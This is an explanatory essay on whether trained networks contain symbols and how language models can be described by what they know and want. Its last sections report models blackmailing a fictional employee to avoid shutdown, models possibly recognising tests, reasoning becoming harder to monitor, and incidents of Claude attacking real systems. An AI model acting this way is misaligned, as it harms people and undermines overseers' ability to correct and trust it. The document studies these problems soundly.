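The answer also depends on where an observer draws the boundary around the system, as it did when Dietterich asked whether the program LEX had learned anything. A network together with its text, its tree search or its proof checker is partly symbolic by design. A correct proof does not show whether the network alone has anything like symbols, because that depends on its internal mechanisms.

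## 2018–2026: do trained networks contain symbols?

A programmer writes the symbols into a symbolic program. The designers of a neural network choose its layout and training data, but the resulting weights are unlabeled, so researchers have to look for any symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thinking requires structured symbols, while Smolensky held that symbols only approximate what networks do. Neither side had a network that could handle ordinary language. By 2025 researchers had many such networks and could change the numbers inside them to see the effects.

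### What would count as a symbol

The dashboard program could store BRIDGE, copy it and compare it with other symbols. In a network, researchers look for something more modest, an internal state that meets two conditions:

- It is the same whenever something plays a certain role, whatever that thing is. "Dogs chase cats" and "foxes chase hens" would share a state for the chaser.
- It has a causal effect on the output. If a researcher replaces the state for one role with the state for another, the answer changes in the way the new role predicts.

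The second condition matters because a network can contain information that it never uses. For example, an observer might be able to work out the length of a sentence from a network's internal numbers even though the length doesn't affect any of the network's answers.

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. The network revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and hidden units, now usually called neurons, process each list separately. The numbers at any moment are the network's activations. To test for a symbol, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, records some of the activations from one run and writes them into the same place during the other.

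Earlier tests measured only behaviour. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks which had learned commands such as "walk twice" and "jump" usually failed at "jump twice". They reported much better results in 2023, after training a standard transformer on many small invented languages instead of one.

### Three steps in Llama3-70B

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for symbols in Meta's language model Llama3-70B. They gave it two complete examples of a pattern and asked it to finish a third. For the pattern ABA, a prompt might be "spoon river spoon, horse ticket horse, lamp cloud …", and the right answer is "lamp". In an ABB pattern, the last two words of each example match instead. The model answered correctly 95% of the time. The words were random, so it could not rely on associations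 between them. Gary Marcus and colleagues had used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn rules.

The swapping test used pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Pattern | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| spoon river spoon, horse ticket horse, lamp cloud … | ABA | lamp |
| river spoon spoon, ticket horse horse, cloud lamp … | ABB | lamp |

Both prompts have the same right answer, and their examples end in the same words. Researchers copied the activations for those final words from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activations represented only "spoon" and "horse", the answer would still be "lamp". If they represented "a repeat of the second word", the model would finish "lamp cloud" with "cloud", which is wrong for both original prompts. Copying the activations pushed the model towards "cloud".

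By repeating such swaps for individual attention heads, Yang and colleagues found three steps:

1. In the early layers, some heads compare the last word of each example with the words before it. They pass on which position matched, and very little about the word itself. In "spoon river spoon", the final "spoon" becomes something like the variable A.
2. In the middle layers, other heads use the variables from the complete examples to predict that the next one will also be A.
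3. In later layers, a third group finds the word that A stands for in the unfinished example and retrieves "lamp".

The last step is close to what Newell thought symbols were for, since the variable A gives the model access to a word stored elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues also switched off the heads that had mattered most in the swaps, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same effect with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them. The model therefore needs these particular heads for this task.

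However, the variables were not perfectly abstract. The states for A and B kept some trace of the words that filled them, unlike a symbol in LISP. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. They ran the swaps on only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the three steps describe how it succeeds and provide little evidence about the 5% of cases in which it fails.

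### Growing a role from scratch

Llama3-70B learned from an enormous mixture of text, which makes it hard to tell where its variables came from. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained much smaller networks on only these patterns. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two items of another.

They first averaged the activations for the third item over many ABA prompts, which gave a typical state a, and over many ABB prompts, which gave a typical state b. Then they took a new ABA prompt and changed the activations z for its third item to

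z − a + b

This swaps the role but leaves whatever is specific to the item unchanged. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the opposite rule's answer.

| Items in the vocabulary | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |

Li and Webb measured these rates when each network first reached 95% accuracy. The networks with 50 or 100 items could therefore do the task, but they apparently relied on statistics about particular items. After much longer training, their flip rates rose sharply too.

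The vocabulary matters, probably because its size determines how many prompts are possible. With 50 items and two rules, there are about 11 million possible prompts, and the 2 million in the training set cover nearly a fifth of them. With 10,000 items, there are about 20 quadrillion possible prompts, so a network that learns about particular combinations will almost never be given the same one again.

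The effect of adding rules is less certain. The ten rules used patterns of five items, such as ABABA, while the two original rules used patterns of three. The longer examples might account for part of the rise from 5% to 95%.

In another experiment, some items appeared only as A during training and others only as B. The flip rate fell from 98% when no items were restricted to almost zero when all were. Yet networks with large vocabularies still gave the right answers when Li and Webb reversed the roles, so a low flip rate may not always mean that a network has failed to learn the rule.

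Li and Webb then trained a plain network without attention, which received all the items at once. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer. They concluded that varied data, rather than the transformer's design, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

The plain network is weaker evidence of variables than its flip rate suggests. In a transformer, the swap changes only the activations for the third item. The plain network has no separate activations for each item, so Li and Webb had to change its whole internal state. That could alter the choice of answer directly, even if the network had no variable for any one item. They acknowledged that it is still unclear how such a network implements the mechanism.

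A small artificial task lets a researcher change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with Llama3-70B's training data. This task also shows that a network can develop role states that nobody designed, but not that Llama3-70B developed its variables for the same reasons. The small transformers reproduced only the first of Llama3-70B's three steps and applied the rule to the new items differently. Because the task has only two rules, the swap distinguishes only "same as the first item" from "same as the second". The task also does not test whether a network can build expressions of any size, which Newell and Simon required of a symbol system.

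### Replacing a network's state with a formula

In August 2026, Smolensky and three colleagues reported a test of whether networks learn anything like his tensor products by themselves (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*). Their method has three stages:

1. Guess which roles the network uses, such as subject, verb and object.
2. Fit a formula that combines a pattern for each word with a pattern for its role, adds up the results and applies one fixed linear transformation. The aim is to match the network's own activations as closely as possible.
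3. Put the formula's numbers in place of the activations, and see whether the network still gives the right answer.

They began with small networks that reversed lists of letters. When the formula gave each letter's position counted from both ends, ten copies of one network got at least 99.98% of new lists right using the formula's numbers. A formula that recorded only which letters were present did very badly. A formula that identified each letter by its neighbours, much as Rumelhart and McClelland had coded the sounds of verbs in 1986, also did very badly compared with the position formula. The position formula fit better even though it had only 21 roles and the neighbour formula had 729, so having more numbers to adjust does not explain its advantage.

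The main experiment used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations in every layer for the variable part of each prompt. With the best choice of roles, accuracy came within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's accuracy on every task.

They could also edit one part of a state. In the earlier example of a tensor product with four units, "dogs chase cats" was 6, 4, 3, −1, and "dogs" as chaser contributed 5, 5, 1, 1. Suppose "foxes" as chaser is 3, 3, 2, 2. Subtracting the dogs and adding the foxes gives

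(6, 4, 3, −1) − (5, 5, 1, 1) + (3, 3, 2, 2) = (4, 2, 4, 0)

which is exactly the pattern for "foxes chase cats". In GPT-OSS, the same kind of edit changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, and the model's answer went from −14 to −34. Another edit moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, and the model then rewrote the sentence as if the prompt had put it there. Over 31 kinds of edit, an average of 90.3% succeeded.

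These edits are a good reply to Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the parts of a tensor product are only imagined. A researcher can subtract one supposed part, add another and predict what the model will do, even though the edit changes every number in the list and no single number stands for either part.

McCoy and colleagues also checked that the formula did not depend on treating "C in third place" as one indivisible item. They left certain pairs of letter and position out of the examples used to fit it, and it could usually still predict the network's state for those pairs. The clearest exceptions were arithmetic in GPT-OSS and one of the small transformers. Where the predictions succeeded, they would have worked only if the network combined letters and positions in a regular way.

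The researchers have to supply the roles, which are easy to guess in the template-based prompts they used. The formula describes how a network arranges information but not how the network produces that arrangement.

The structure also looks approximate. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the activations for the full stop after it. For complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it succeeded 71% of the time with the real activations and 96% with the formula's version. They concluded that the real state is a noisy version of a tidy symbolic one, which supports Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the formula starts from the correct words and roles, so it can restore details that the model had lost. But the separate network had not been trained on the formula's version,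 and it could hardly have reconstructed sentences from it so well if the real activations were not organised in a similar way.

### Does the challenge still stand?

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion two months earlier in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They examined the network that Lake and Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

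That network translates invented words into rows of coloured discs. Some words name a colour, and others are instructions:

- "Red thrice" means three red discs.
- "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red.
- "X after Y" means the discs for Y followed by the discs for X.

(The real words were nonsense like "dax" and "fep".) The network gets a few examples in its prompt and must work out a new command. One colour appears in the examples only on its own, so the network must combine it with the instructions for the first time.

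Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the examples but replaced the command with 100 random ones, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 commands, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. One command had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", with blue as the new colour. It means blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red, but the network gave that answer in only 46% of cases. Lake and Baroni had reported success with a command that differed only in using the new colour in all three places. That test was easier than it looks, because the answer is six discs of the same colour and their order doesn't matter.

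The network's accuracy depended on which colour was new, though the choice should have made no difference. On the same command, the network was right 62% of the time when green was the new colour and 16% of the time when yellow was. Shuffling the examples in the prompt helped, but accuracy with yellow still reached only 41%.

The network also failed to extend its instructions to new numbers of discs. In training, every instruction had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word for "repeat five times", but not for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new versions, and one trained without any instruction producing four discs could not reliably learn "repeat four times", although its training had included three and five.

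These results are strong evidence against the claim that this training method makes a network systematic, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that current networks with generic designs do not behave systematically. Nearly all the experiments used one small network and retrained versions of it. For large language models, the paper cites only GPT-4's 58% on Lake and Baroni's original task, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Goodale and Mascarenhas also did not test people on their new commands, though it is hard to believe that people would learn to repeat something three and five times but not four.

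Their other argument would apply even to a network that never made a mistake. Suppose a language has only four sentences, "a sees a", "a sees b", "b sees a" and "b sees b". A network could store all four as a list, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four rather than just three. If a mind builds its sentences from "a", "b" and "sees", it gets all four unless something prevents it. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that a symbolic program needs an extra restriction to accept "a sees b" but reject "b sees a", so a symbolic system is systematic by default.

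Li and Webb's experiments suggest how a defender of networks might respond. If varied data reliably leads networks to develop roles, and all children hear the same words in many roles, we should expect all children to become systematic. Systematicity would then result from experience, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted it to follow from the design of the mind. Which explanation is better depends partly on whether people who hear much less varied language still become systematic, which experiments on networks cannot show.

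McCoy and colleagues suggested that a network might have well-organised states for the combinations it has met and still mishandle new ones, which would reconcile their findings with failures like those of the disc network. An older program, word2vec, learned a list of numbers for each word, and these seemed to obey sums such as king − man + woman = queen. But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, nothing in its training would have moved that word's numbers towards the right values. If networks have the same limitation, finding symbolic structure inside one does not guarantee that it will behave as a symbolic program would.

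### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, drew on Marr's levels to propose that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, and networks describe how it solves it. For instance, the rules of English grammar define which sentences are correct, but a speaker's brain might follow those rules closely without containing them.

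They mainly argue that behaviour alone can no longer prove that a mind uses symbols. Psychologists used to cite people's ability to combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples as evidence of symbols, but networks now do all three to some extent. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data.

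Griffiths and colleagues still gave symbols an important role. Language models learn from text, code and mathematics, which are products of symbolic systems, and this training seems essential to their abilities. They also listed gaps between networks and people. Changing the capitalization of a dangerous request or misspelling a word in it can make a model respond unsafely. Language models need trillions of words to learn language, while a child needs perhaps 10 to 100 million.

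Griffiths and colleagues used Lake and Baroni's work as one of their main examples of progress, so the failures found by Goodale and Mascarenhas weaken that part of their case. The experiments on Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS raise a different difficulty, because if a model passes variables from one layer to the next, symbols describe part of its process as well as the problem it solves. Griffiths and colleagues had allowed for this, saying that a deeper understanding of how networks work might bring symbols back into theories of mental processes. McCoy and Webb each co-wrote both the Griffiths paper and one of the later ones, so the papers differ mostly on how close a network has to come to a symbol system before we call its process symbolic.

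### What single neurons stand for

For years, studies of single neurons seemed to support Smolensky's view that the basic elements of a network do not each stand for a concept. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of unrelated inputs, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers often trained a second network to separate the mixtures.

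In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread much of this evidence. Cammarata blamed the confusion in that image network mainly on its architecture and on weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. For language models, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

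Anthropic's research programme produced similar evidence the following month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in a small Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

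This does not make a large model easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, that one model did not need most of its neurons for any given token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the test to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most were related to the fact.

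The claim that single units carry no concepts now looks too strong, but Smolensky was right that a network can spread one piece of knowledge over many units. The neuron results are also compatible with those of McCoy and colleagues, because a neuron with a single function can add a pattern across all the numbers in a token's list. The list then mixes the contributions of many neurons, even if each contribution has a clear meaning.

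A neuron with a clear meaning is not enough for a symbol system because, as with Fodor and Pylyshyn's labelled units, the meaning does not supply any structure. A neuron that adds "John" does not determine whether John is chasing Mary or Mary is chasing John. To distinguish these cases, the network also has to connect John with a role.

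## 2023–2026: describing language models by what they know and want

The experiments on Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS looked for symbols inside language models, but most people describe these models from the outside. A user who says that a chatbot knows French and is trying to help is giving a knowledge-level description, like the passenger who said that the dashboard box knew the bridge was closed. Newell died long before such models existed, and the researchers who have measured what the models know and how training changes their behavior did not set out to test his theory. They have not endorsed a knowledge-level interpretation of their results.

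### Why 29 is harder than 30

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposed studying language models at David Marr's three levels: the problem a model solves, its representations and steps, and its units and weights. Psychologists have to guess what problem evolution shaped the mind to solve, but a language model's developers chose its training objective, which is mainly to predict the next token of a text. To show what this objective can explain, Ku and colleagues gave the example of GPT-4, which counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

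A system that predicts text has to weigh the evidence in the prompt against how common each answer is in its training text. If the list favours 29 over 30 by four to one, but 30 is ten times as common in the training text, the combined odds are 10 to 4 in favour of 30. The system then predicts better by answering 30, even though the correct count is 29.

A user who says that GPT-4 knows how to count and wants to answer correctly would expect it to count to 29 and to 30 equally well. When it doesn't, Newell would have looked for the cause in the program. Ku and colleagues found the cause at the top level of their analysis, much as John Anderson had explained forgetting by the structure of the environment.

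However, a training objective may not be a goal of the finished model. Evolution favoured people who had children, but people rarely make everyday choices for that purpose. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, also used Marr's levels, and pointed out that researchers keep failing to predict models' abilities from the objective, the training data and the architecture. They discussed Newell only for his and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis and for Soar, which they contrasted with networks that hold information as lists of numbers.

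Ku and colleagues reported that models choosing between gambles almost always took the one with the highest expected value if they could write out their reasoning first. When they could not, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. This fits Newell's later view that knowledge-level predictions work best for people who have time to think.

### Tacit knowledge

A model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" may have learned where the tower is, or only which word follows that phrase. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described tacit knowledge, a concept that could separate the two cases. It lies between explicit knowledge, where a system stores a rule and looks it up, and mere conformity, where the system's behaviour happens to match the rule. A system with tacit knowledge does not store the rule, but something inside it causes the behaviour that the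 rule describes.

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argued that some language models meet them:

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs are about something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower are.
- **Causal systematicity.** A single internal mechanism accounts for all the answers that depend on the same fact. A network that had memorised each question separately would fail this condition even if it gave the same answers.
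- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs on the same subject share some property that brings the right mechanism into play.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition. A network's pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from its pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs may have no property in common. Budding replied that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models represent words that have similar meanings with similar lists of numbers, and this could be enough to engage the same mechanism.

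The main evidence comes from an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They changed some weights in one layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also gave the new location when the prompt was worded differently, while its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised each wording separately, the edit should have changed its answer to only one of them.

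Budding called this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to other wordings, and some altered unrelated answers. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well, so the method Meng's group used to locate a fact may not show where the model stores it. Some philosophers deny that tacit states are knowledge, because someone can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it.

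The weaker third condition also adds little to the second. Similar patterns matter only if they engage the same mechanism, and the evidence for that is again the editing experiment.

Newell required less of a system's internal structure than Davies did, though Budding does not make this comparison. By Newell's definition, a network that had memorised the answer to every question would have the same knowledge as one that used a shared mechanism to answer them, provided that the two always behaved alike. But Newell expected an agent to use its knowledge for every goal it has. If a model correctly said which city the Colosseum is in when asked in ten different wordings, but then planned a Paris holiday around visiting it, an observer would have good reason to stop saying that the model knows where the Colosseum is.

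### Right answers that a model never gives

A model can also contain information about a right answer without ever producing it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Their method had three steps:

1. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model, and added the right answer if it was missing.
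2. They scored every answer by the probability that the model would produce it, and by the probability that the model would call it true when asked. A third score came from a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on other questions to judge answers from the model's activations.
3. They paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often the right one scored higher. This share was their measure of knowledge.

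One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and the model Gemma 2 9B mixed them up:

| Answer | Right? | Chance of producing it | Chance of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
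| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

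Gekhman and colleagues called this hidden knowledge. By Newell's definition, which they did not discuss, the model does not know the answer. If it is trying to answer correctly and fails 1,000 times, an observer who assumes it knows the answer will predict its behaviour less accurately. Newell tested for missing knowledge by asking whether the system's existing structures and processes could produce the right action with unlimited processing. The probe is not an existing process, because the researchers added it. The model and the probe together may know something that the model alone does not.

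On this view, the model's own judgement of whether an answer is true is a fairer test. That judgement ranked answers better than the model's probability of producing them did, but worse than the probe. A system that proposed answers and then checked them could therefore recover some of the missing facts, but only if the right answers were among those it proposed. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick from the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the options.

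### Empty shelves and lost keys

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated storage from access without looking inside a model, which let them test commercial systems. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each fact, repeating each question eight times. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also usually answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction.

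GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models in the test, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they had to answer at once. When they could reason first, which developers call thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%. In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not state directly, and only 5–20% of those it had not encoded.

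Models' failures on obscure facts were also mostly failures to access what they had encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It could directly recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited.

Calderon and colleagues' account is close to Newell's view of a representation as knowledge plus access, although they took their terms from research on human memory. The two accounts use "know" differently. Newell's test allows any amount of processing, so it also counts facts that a model can reach only by thinking. By that standard, the strongest models knew more than 80% of the facts.

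### Facts that work in one direction

A language model may correctly name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a fair test has to reverse the relation as well as the names. For example, the reverse of "Ann is Bob's mother" is "Bob is Ann's child", not "Bob is Ann's mother".

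One cause is the way models learn. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model that stores its associations in a table of weights. One part of the table links Oasis to the Boardwalk, and another links the Boardwalk to Oasis. Training on the forward fact changes the first part but leaves the second at zero.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) offers a different explanation, which is that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. "Night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. This is a good reason for a network not to reverse sentences by default, but it doesn't justify the mistake about Oasis, because both questions depend on the same event.

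*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what happens inside a network when training overcomes its failure to reverse facts. The simplest experiment used 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations. The network saw nearly all the facts in both directions, but 200 only forwards. With ordinary next-token training, it could reverse almost none of the 200. The researchers then hid parts of each fact and trained the network to fill them in. Two versions of this method reached 100% and 99.5% accuracy on the reversed facts. On facts about invented celebrities, they reached 86.4% and 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, accuracy fell back to zero.

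The network's activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, but they should have been similar if it had stored one fact that served both directions. A simple classifier also could not reliably distinguish a fact and its reverse from certain pairs of different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the network probably stores two separate entries, though they could not rule out a more complicated link between them. An observer who says that the network knows the fact predicts its answers correctly whether it stores one entry or two. The difference could matter if somebody corrected one entry and left the other wrong.

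The failure is only partial in the commercial models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and that thinking cut the gap from nine points to two. On multiple-choice questions, reversed facts were no harder than direct ones. The researchers took this as evidence that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it. But a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk lists Oasis among the options, so a model can start from the band and use the forward fact.

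Somebody could find a reversed fact in the small network by querying it about all 1,000 entities in the forward direction, just as Newell's clerk could search a telephone directory for the name that goes with a number. The network cannot do this itself, because it gives one answer and stops, so by Newell's test it does not know the reversed fact. GPT-5 can propose several bands and check each one while reasoning, so by the same test it knows many facts that it misses at first.

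### What training does to goals

Newell thought that an agent's goals were fairly stable and that an observer could work them out from several actions. Developers can try to change a language model's goals and then see how it acts.

Anthropic tests its Claude models with fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email has been told to serve American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed Kyle, reasoning that a shutdown would stop them from serving those interests. If the goal in its instructions were the model's only goal, it would also choose blackmail under Newell's principle of rationality.

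Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases across three such tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

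A very different set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

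Training on cases close to the test did not improve the model's behavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained that way.

Newell's comparison of goals and knowledge to the unknowns in an equation helps explain this, although Kutasov and colleagues did not use it. Ten thousand examples of refusing the same temptation are like ten thousand copies of x + y = 10. They fit both a model that objects to blackmail and one that has learned to refuse in stories of this type. Advice on a copyright dispute is more like a second equation, which narrows the possible values of x and y.

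Even the identity of the agent is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the model read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned from science fiction. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. An observer who wants to ascribe stable goals therefore has to decide whether the goals belong to the network or to the character called Claude.

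OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in similar settings, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic chats and tasks, the choice of documents made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefits of their own documents survived later training. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that training on documents about good conduct is not enough by itself.

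Writing for another team at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice examples. Kutasov and colleagues found that approach after trying several methods that did worse, and they tested it mostly on older models.

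### When to look inside

Predicting a model's behavior from its goals is reasonable when it has shown the same goals in many situations and the new one resembles them. For example, a programmer can expect a coding assistant to try to fix a bug without knowing anything about the assistant's weights. The prediction is also more reliable when the model has time to think, since it can then use more of what it knows.

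A good test record supports such predictions only within limits. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time, because a model with a 1% rate would get through all 300 only about once in 20 attempts. This holds only if later situations come from the same distribution as the trials. Kutasov and colleagues similarly noted that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their tests did not guarantee that it would be safe elsewhere.

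Researchers need to examine a model's mechanism when two descriptions fit its record equally well but predict different conduct in a case that matters. A model that objects to blackmail and one that recognises the test would both score 0%, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them. Reading the model's written reasoning may help, but Lindsey warned that this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team has therefore put more work into reading activations directly, including when investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems.
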